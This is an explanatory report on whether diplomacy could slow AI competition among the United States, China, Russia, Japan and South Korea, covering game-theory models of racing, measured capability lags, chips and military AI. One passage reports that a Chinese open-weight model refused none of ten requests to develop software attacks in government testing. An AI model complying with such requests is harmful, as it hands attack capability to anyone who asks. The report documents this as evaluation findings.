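# Whether diplomacy can slow the AI race between the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea

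## What an AI arms race is and what slowing it would mean

An AI arms race is a competition in which each country speeds up its work on artificial intelligence because it expects its rivals to do the same. The phrase usually refers to the United States and China, which lead AI development. Russia, Japan and South Korea also compete, with smaller and very different resources. Governments have many diplomatic tools for restraining such a race, from treaties to emergency telephone lines, but specialists disagree about whether any could work for AI. They disagree partly because people use "race" for at least three different contests and "slowing" for at least four different policies.

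### Three contests under one name

The most closely watched contest is over frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Strategists worry about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at nearly all cognitive work, and then to superintelligence, which would far exceed them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a state as racing to AGI only if the wish to get there before others is the main driver of its actions on frontier AI. On that definition, a country can spend heavily on AI without racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that an AGI race was under way, because governments were putting little money into the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many frontier models for anyone to run. In *Superintelligence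 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still hold that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They limit the claim to what China says and does in public, and a secret programme would leave little public trace.

Armed forces are in a separate contest to put AI into weapons, planning and intelligence work. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said that "military AI is going to be a race". The defence analyst Paul Scharre disputed the stronger phrase "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires rivals' military spending to grow by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a usual 4 to 5 percent. An outside estimate put US military spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In a later interview with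 Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition", in which the military that best reorganises itself around AI gains the advantage. He partly concedes that the spending test is flawed because AI cannot be counted the way ships can. Private companies pay for most AI development, so a military contest could become intense without showing up in defence budgets.

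The third contest is over the inputs that supply compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models: advanced chips, the machines that make them, and electricity for data centres. Leads in these inputs last longer. Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that advances in models spread within months through papers, copying and the hiring of researchers, while leads in the most advanced chip-making equipment have lasted for decades.

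An agreement could easily affect one contest but not the others. Limits on training frontier models, for example, would not stop an army from fitting existing software to drones. A chip shortage, however, would affect all three contests.

### The security dilemma, and the objection to "race"

States may speed up AI development out of fear rather than ambition. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites the scholar Charles Glaser's qualification that making a rival less safe may deter an attack, but is a mistake when the rival's response leaves the first state no safer than before. For example, Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States would do if its competitors let machines make battlefield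 decisions faster than people can, even if the decisions are bad. If each side automates to keep up, neither gains an advantage and both lose control over how a war escalates.

AI makes the dilemma worse because rivals cannot easily judge each other's strength. Rendall and colleagues note that AI cannot be counted the way planes and missiles can, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. A large lead also frightens the side that is behind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

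Critics say that "race" is the wrong word. Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that a race needs a prize that only one side can enjoy and that neither can shut the other out of. AI models are nearly the opposite. OpenAI has barred Chinese users from its models, and anyone can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes without depriving others of them. The argument is good for commercial models but weaker for military superiority, which two rivals cannot both have.

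Arbel and Tokson object that the AI race has no finish line. A leader's progress also tends to help its competitors advance. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. The most likely exception is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors with less and less human work. If those gains compound, a short lead could become decisive, which would be something like a finish line. Much of the dispute over the word "race" depends on whether this will happen, and Arbel and Tokson doubt it because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power.

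The AI race has no finish line and no agreed measure of who is winning. Bauschard asks "lead in what?" and lists benchmark scores, robotics, cyber defence, manufacturing and other areas in which different countries may lead at the same time. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* similarly argues that, with so many statistics available, a careful selection can support any story. The United States and China may also want different things. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) reports that a Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo described hundreds of smaller firms working on products with immediate uses, especially robots, with AGI a secondary interest. This is one expert's description, and Kulacki grants that the large Chinese companies pursue AGI too.

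Calling AI competition a "race" has effects of its own. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how American politicians use the race with China as an argument against regulating AI companies at home. Arbel and Tokson go further, arguing that such talk creates the security dilemma, because each country sees the other's announced plans to speed up as a threat. The competition can still be real, and can push governments to hurry, even if "race" is a poor name for it.

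### Four things that "slowing" can mean

Slowing the AI race, in the strict sense, means that a capability arrives later than it otherwise would have. If an understanding between rivals causes a capability due in two years to arrive in three, diplomacy has slowed the race by a year. The same delay could instead come from a chip shortage, or from a company holding back a product for its own reasons. Nobody can directly observe when the capability would have arrived without diplomacy, so any claim that diplomacy slowed the race rests on an estimate.

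A halt is more drastic than a slowdown because it stops development, either for a time or beyond a set limit. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus on its safety.

Slowing only a rival is a different policy, carried out mainly through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making equipment or access to them abroad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this as part of racing, since a state that wants to arrive first will avoid slowing itself and try to slow its competitors. The policy may also backfire. Kulacki reports the view that decades of American restrictions sped China up by pushing it towards self-reliance, though he accepts that nobody can know how China would have developed without them. Slowing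 a rival is also relevant to how much a country can slow its own development. Bauschard reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, argues that companies in democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects.

Finally, governments can try to make AI development safer at its current pace, through shared safety research, common tests or a line for reporting accidents. Serious safety rules usually still slow development a little, because tests take time.

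### A worked example

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, shows why two states might race even if both would prefer not to. Take two states that each either restrain or race, with payoffs on an arbitrary scale:

| Outcome | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| Payoff to a state that restrains alone | 0 | 0 |
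| Payoff to a state that races alone | 3 | 5 |

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the last row of the table. The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back.

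Let *p* be the chance that the other state restrains. In both games, restraint has an average payoff of 4*p*. In the stag hunt, racing has an average payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is at least as good as racing only if *p* is at least 2/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing has an average payoff of 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint would match that only if *p* were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability, so racing is always better. Reassurance can make restraint the better choice in the stag hunt by raising *p*, but in the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs themselves have to change, for example through a penalty for racing.

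More rivals make the stag hunt harder. In a group of five countries, each faces four others. Suppose that each of the four restrains with probability 0.9, independently, and that a single racer is enough to spoil restraint for the rest. The chance that all four restrain is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 0.66, which is just under the threshold, although 0.9 would be ample with only one rival. The calculation is deliberately harsh because it gives the weakest of the four the same power to end the arrangement as the strongest. It also assumes that their choices are unconnected. If three of them would follow whatever the strongest did, the chance could be as high as 0.9.

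Researchers disagree about which game fits the real contest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A side that pauses alone then loses security at once, and everyone cuts safety to the minimum. But that formula contains no term for a disaster that strikes both sides, so the result follows almost directly from the assumption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise it in steps. They lower the value of mutual racing because of catastrophic risk, then lower the value of racing alone because the winner may not be able to dominate the losers, and finally raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation brings benefits of its own. Before the last step, racing alone is worth exactly as much as mutual restraint, and restraint is as good a choice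 as racing only if the other side is certain to restrain too. Their stag hunt therefore depends on cooperation working reasonably well, which sceptics deny.

The AI race may involve more than one kind of dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models handle such dilemmas, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is roughly right, rivals will find it easier to agree on safety practices than on the pace of AI development.

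The example leaves out three things that matter a good deal.

**Unequal rivals.** *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models a race between a front-runner and a laggard. In this model, the temptation to sprint is greatest when the two are nearly level. When the gap is wider, the front-runner may pause because it fears catastrophe, while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake.

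States in an arms race choose repeatedly, so a rival can respond to cheating later, and the risk of disaster accumulates. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development scores more points than safe development in every round. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety therefore gives the higher expected score once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent.

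**Harm that falls on all.** Suppose that racing by either state lowers both states' payoffs by 2 points on average, through accidents whose effects cross borders. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 3, for mutual racing from 2 to 0, and for restraining alone from 0 to −2. Mutual restraint still brings 4. The game is now a stag hunt, again with a threshold of 2/3. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. At that risk, a catastrophe that lowered payoffs by about 13 points would produce the average loss of 2. At a risk of 1 percent, it would have to lower them by 200. Governments act on the risk they believe in, so persuading them that the risk is high can change the game as surely as a treaty can.

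### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

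In most cases, the model gives a higher risk of disaster when more teams race and when teams know more about capabilities. A team has more to gain from cutting corners on safety if it knows a rival is close behind. With two teams, full enmity, and capability varying over a range twice as wide as safety does, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if every team knows everyone's. With five teams, the figures are 60, 67 and 67 percent. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team figures to 0, 19 and 23 percent.

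The finding about knowledge concerns only how capable rivals are. The model contains no agreement that anyone could break, so the finding is not evidence against inspections that check whether a state keeps its word. Even in the model, open knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. At full enmity, the model counts a disaster as no worse than losing to a rival, so its figures for that case probably overstate the risks that governments would run if they feared extinction more than defeat.

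### Where the main views part

There are four competing views about what to do. The first is that the United States must keep its lead because it cannot count on its rivals to restrain themselves. The second is that the rivals should agree to halt or limit frontier development, since a disaster would harm them all. The third, more modest view is that they should leave the pace of development alone and seek agreement only on accidents and military limits. The fourth is that diplomacy should extend beyond the United States and China to wider institutions and to smaller powers with some leverage of their own. Supporters of these views disagree about whether anyone could detect a secret violation in time, what past arms control shows about rivals limiting themselves, and how far one political movement can change what states do.

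## How the United States and China compare

The best American AI models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, probably by about half a year. Almost every argument about slowing the race depends on that figure, because it limits how long the United States could hold back before China caught up. But the figure is uncertain, and estimates from 2026 range from about three to eight months, depending on what the testers measured. The gap in computing power is far wider than the gap in models.

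### How far behind Chinese models are

A lag in months is the time since an American developer released a model as good as China's best model today. To measure it, testers have to combine each model's results into a single score. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI (2026) has also used the index to compare closed models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This is nearly a comparison of the United States with China, since the highest-scoring open-weight models in early 2026 were Chinese.

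In its April 2026 evaluation, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) scored China's DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. The 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI uses a method from exam marking that estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ together from all the results, with the chance that a model solves a task given by 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applies the same method to a newer Chinese model.

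The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Models attempted 70 short tasks and then attacked simulated company networks, which required long chains of steps without human help.

| Tester | Models that trail | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | General | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
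| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

The lag seems to have narrowed between 2025 and the middle of 2026. AISI, for instance, had measured six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag has probably widened again since. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). In the autumn, the best public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions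 are under threat as models may fall behind*.

The gap in points has therefore doubled, but Artificial Analysis changed the index in between, and Chinese models do slightly worse on the tests it added. The lag in months changed less. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article projects that the lag could reach nine months if American restrictions are effective, but nobody has measured a lag that long in 2026.

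### Why the measures disagree

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, looked equal to American models in one evaluation but well behind them in another. It finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the text ranking of Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited this as a sign that the American lead might have collapsed. A week after the release, British and American testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. The testers also asked for working attacks on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while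 the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Both results can be right, because people who compare two chat answers rarely set a task that would take a human expert 20 hours, as the network attack would. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the uneven scores may also come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Several leading Chinese companies deny depending on distillation. Uneven scores are weak evidence for it, since a company short of compute might also do less training for long tasks.

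Developers also choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, the model was about two months behind the American frontier, rather than eight. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that no developer could have seen. On a public set of school-competition maths problems, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent. On CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because people with private tests often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

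Even with one index and one set of scores, the estimated gap between American and Chinese models depends on which American model is used for comparison. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three options, which are to use the frontier model just above the Chinese one, use the one just below it, or fit smooth curves to both sets of scores and measure the distance between them. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher at 153.5, had come out five months earlier, and GPT-5, which scored slightly lower at 150, had come out more than eight months earlier. The statistical uncertainty is even larger. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a model released three days later, so a single release isn't enough to determine the size of the gap.

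Percentage gaps deserve much less weight than the press gives them. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent, or 39 points, in March. A percentage of an ability rating means very little, because such ratings have no natural zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating from CAISI is 37 percent below GPT-5.5's. If CAISI added 10,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 4 percent without any change in either model.

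CAISI compares only publicly released models, so its comparisons miss any that either side has built but not released. For hard, long tasks, results from private tests are the best guide, and they support the longer estimates of the lag. Six to eight months is probably a better guess than three or four.

### Chinese open-weight models

For a lot of ordinary work, Chinese models' lag of several months hardly matters. In a test described in El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for an invented coffee shop, and most of the sites worked fully. The website cost $48.99 to build with Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. OpenAI's budget model was also cheap, at $4.35. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, which they host on local servers. Polsia, a start-up in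 San Francisco, cut its AI spending from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Its founder said that he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem, which reflects how the two countries' models generally compete, the Chinese on price and the American on quality.

Chinese companies turned to open models partly because they lacked the best chips. DW (2026) describes them as building on "good enough" technology because American export controls kept those chips out of reach. Not all of them release their best models openly. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a paid service, like American flagship models.

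A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users, improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation or withdraw the model, according to AISI. The safeguards are often weak even at release. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten requests to develop software attacks. AISI puts the lag of open models behind the frontier at four to seven months, so defenders have roughly that long before a frontier model's hacking capabilities are available to anyone with enough hardware. AISI adds that the figure does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps of April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could limit future models, but it could not recall the ones already in Russian, Japanese or Korean hands.

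### Chips, money, power and researchers

The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice on global problems. Its lead of about six months is surprisingly short for such a large advantage. If leading developers quadrupled the compute behind their best model every year and nothing else mattered, a 16-fold advantage would produce a two-year lead.

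The American lead in computing power matters less than its size implies, partly because national totals include the chips that serve customers, and American companies have many more customers. Chinese developers also use computing power more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its much rougher estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out about five and a half months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

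Chinese companies also benefit from following American ones. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, they distil American models, copy efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, read published research and, in some cases, benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. The second figure is a guess about a hypothetical case, but if it is even roughly right, American companies have lost about half of the lead they could have had, and Chinese progress depends in part on American progress.

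Chinese companies have gained access to American chips by renting computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, but the US Commerce Department recently tightened the rules on such rentals. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, has allegedly delayed its releases as a result, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's Ascend chips and rewriting its software to suit them. If the report about Zhipu is right, Chinese chips cannot yet make up for the lost access, either because there are too few of them or because switching is slow. Chinese chip production also relies on foreign machines and memory chips, areas in which Japan and South Korea are strong. A determined effort by Huawei could still change this over several years. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, cites Huawei's attempt to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside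 China as a reason to doubt that controls can hold China back.

The American lead in money is just as large. DW notes that American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier AI, and 80,000 Hours puts the combined earnings of China's six leading AI companies at about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Z.ai took in only $105 million in 2025, but its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. Investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026, nearly ten times its value when it listed in January, and a Chinese developer that can raise money on those terms will not stop for lack of revenue.

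China leads in one input, electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States, but this does not put it ahead in AI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian complains that American debate keeps mistaking resources for useful capabilities. Electricity without the chips to use it is a good example. If China solved its chip problem, its electricity supply could become a real advantage.

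China is closing the gap with the United States in AI talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of them stay there to work. The gap in models has also narrowed a good deal since 2023, with an apparent setback in late 2026. There is little sign that the gap in installed compute is narrowing, and the tighter rules on renting compute should widen it.

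### What each government says it is racing for

The American government says openly that it is in a race. The White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts". The goal of the race is less clear. Since September 2026 the administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its official name for AI in general. Trump's statement in November that the United States was proud to lead the world in superintelligence, reported by VOA, is not evidence of a race to superintelligence in the usual sense. The race is partly about sales. In July Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told American diplomats to advertise American AI products and to describe efforts to build rival systems as a waste of resources.

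China's leaders talk more about spreading AI than about winning. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and called open-source AI a "historic opportunity". In *How the US Can Counter China’s Emerging Tech Trap*, Cronin and Lai (2026) argue that China plans to export chips, cloud services, models, technical standards and training as a package, and they expect countries that buy it to find it hard to leave. Both work at the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, and they want Washington to fund a competing package. Beijing's announcements fit the ambition they describe, but their warning that buyers will become dependent is mostly a forecast.

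China may care more about deployment than about superintelligence. The best direct testimony comes from the Chinese expert whom Kulacki heard in Tokyo, who said that the idea of AGI drives neither Communist Party policy nor the investment decisions of local governments and entrepreneurs. China's behaviour fits that account fairly well. It has overtaken the United States in the rollout of robots. Many of its companies also still publish their best models, which is one reason Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that an AGI race was under way.

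There is also substantial evidence on the other side. The large Chinese companies do pursue AGI, and Kimi K3 was an attempt to match the best American models, not a cheap tool for factories. A shortage of compute could also explain much of what looks like a preference for applications and cheap models. A country with a sixteenth of its rival's compute would concentrate on these whether or not its leaders wanted superintelligence. The two aims are also compatible, since a better model makes the whole export package easier to sell.

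China's drive to deploy and export AI is documented, but the claim that its government is indifferent to superintelligence is so far an inference from one expert's view and from behaviour that has other explanations, such as a shortage of advanced chips. A large increase in China's supply of these chips would be a good test. The claim would look right if the extra chips went mostly into robots and cheap services, whereas scarcity would be the better explanation if they went into ever larger training runs. This matters to diplomats because a government that cares little about superintelligence would give up little by agreeing not to build it, and would object far more to limits on chips or exports.

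### Military AI

The gap between commercial models is a poor guide to the military balance. An army does not need the newest model to sort drone footage or plan supply routes, and either army can run open-weight models on its own machines without the developer's knowledge. If Scharre is right that the contest is mainly about adoption, a force that uses a year-old model well could beat one that has the latest model but doesn't know how to use it.

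More is public about the American side. The United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, which is evidence that it wants to organise around such weapons but little evidence of how well they work. American officials have said that software helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024, and the Israeli army has said that it used AI to help generate targets in Gaza. Both insist that people made the final decisions. Human approval is a weak safeguard if it takes only a few seconds, and outsiders can rarely check how long those people had to think.

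Evidence about China comes mostly from outside analysts. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, have sought to use AI to make decisions faster and act before their adversaries can. His account describes the military's aims but does not establish which AI systems Chinese units use or how much their commanders trust them.

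The link between China's AI companies and its army is also disputed. The Cairo Review essay asserts that the companies with the most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. Even if so, that would not be very reassuring, because the army could download their open-weight models like anyone else.

Liao warns that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. Liao also concedes that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. Without them, it is hard to say which decisions a limit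 should cover.

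## What Russia, Japan and South Korea are building and what they control

Russia, Japan and South Korea have no frontier models, and none of them could build one soon without foreign chips. They matter to a slowdown because Japanese and South Korean companies make materials and components that every frontier developer depends on, and because Russia is already using AI in a war and could refuse any limit on AI weapons.

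### Russia

Russia has two serious developers of large models. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, makes GigaChat, and the search company Yandex makes YandexGPT and an assistant called Alice. Sanctions helped both by driving out Western products. *消失的大国* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Yandex's browser, which includes Alice, has 71 million monthly users. It also cites internal tests in which YandexGPT 5.1 Pro matched leading commercial models on more than 60 percent of tasks specific to Russian, though such tests reveal little about coding or research.

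Estimates of Russia's lag differ widely. German Gref, who runs Sberbank, said in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, and Chinese ones another six months behind American ones, according to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских*. He blamed a shortage of computing power and expected the lag to last. His estimate deserves some suspicion because Sberbank sells one of the Russian models. Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) puts Russia years behind China and the United States.

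A rough calculation suggests that Russia had enough compute to follow some way behind China but not to match the leading American models. When Yandex unveiled its three supercomputers in 2021, they had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips in total. Each chip can do at most 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and developers get perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so the three machines together could do about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, a model like China's Kimi K2.5 would have taken all three machines nearly five months to train, and one like GPT-5 more than four years. The real times would be longer, because experiments, failed runs and customers also need chips.

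Ukrainian drones then put all three machines out of service. They hit Yandex data centres in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir between 8 and 11 October 2026, and a Sberbank AI centre in Balakovo on 14 October. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) explains that even a small fire can do serious harm because Yandex cools its equipment with outside air. Smoke probably carried soot onto the circuit boards, where carbon conducts electricity and causes short circuits. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) estimates that the sites hit that month held about 11 percent of Russia's data-centre capacity, and cites a report that full repairs could take up to six months. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet-rights group, told the Associated Press that he wasn't sure a year would be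 enough. His pessimism is more plausible for AI than for ordinary services, because Yandex restored most of its cloud services within days by using other data centres but cannot easily buy more A100s.

Russia is short of AI chips because of sanctions. Bikbov notes in *Искусственный, суверенный, свой* that the large Russian models run on American chips obtained through "parallel imports", meaning resale without the maker's consent. Huxiu reports that Russian factories can mass-produce chips only at 90 to 180 nanometres, a standard that the leading manufacturers had reached by about 2004. SITA's *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii, Putin varuje pred prenikaním cudzích hodnôt* puts Russia's total data-centre capacity at roughly 1.8 gigawatts, compared with 50.4 in the United States and 30.9 in China. These figures probably understate Russia's disadvantage, because AI computing power depends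 on which chips a data centre contains. The United States has only 1.6 times China's data-centre capacity but around 16 times its AI computing power.

The Kremlin wants AI to raise productivity and offset a labour shortage that the war and emigration have worsened. It also wants control over AI. Putin said in November that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of users. Russia's first AI law, most of which took effect on 1 September 2026, follows from that concern. It covers models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A "sovereign" model must be wholly Russian, while a "national" one may include open foreign components. Bikbov writes that developers of both get state support and access to government data, but must show that their models respect Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". RTVI's *Суверенный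 и национальный* adds that the government may decide where only such models are allowed. Neither account mentions any test for dangerous capabilities.

A GigaChat developer said that Russia's security services make sure the chatbot's answers fit official values, according to Glavcom's *Війна проти України руйнує амбіції Путіна у сфері штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report. The chatbot declines to give examples of how Putin's opponents criticise him. Moscow hopes to sell this kind of state control to other governments, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026).

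Russia is far more advanced in using AI than in building it. Charter97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg analysis, lists uses in censorship, face recognition, propaganda bots and attack-drone guidance. The war has also given the Russian army battlefield data that no other country has. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, says that Russia already sends AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones against Kyiv, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*. He adds that automatic target recognition still makes many errors, yet Russia plans to put AI into more Gerans and into cheap cruise missiles in 2027. Russia is unlikely to welcome rules about reliability, since it accepts frequent mistakes in weapons it fires at cities.

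Russia increasingly relies on China for AI models. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) attributes the trend to the models' low prices and their ability to run on Russian servers. Customers of the main Russian cloud platforms increased their use of foreign models several times over in 2026, and most of the demand moved to Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek, according to Kommersant. The new law makes this easier, because a Russian company can apparently build on a Chinese open-weight model and still call the result "national". Beijing could withhold future models and the hardware to run them, while Russia has no comparable leverage over the AI industry of China or any other country.

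### Japan

Japan's models are modest. Tsuzumi 2, which the telecoms company NTT released in 2025, has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single chip. SoftBank and the start-up Preferred Networks have built larger models, mainly to work well in Japanese. For the 2026 financial year, the government budgeted 387.3 billion yen (about $2.5 billion) for domestic foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others adapt, and for "physical AI", which controls robots and machines. That money could produce good factory robots, but it is tiny compared with American spending and poorly suited to pursuing superintelligence.

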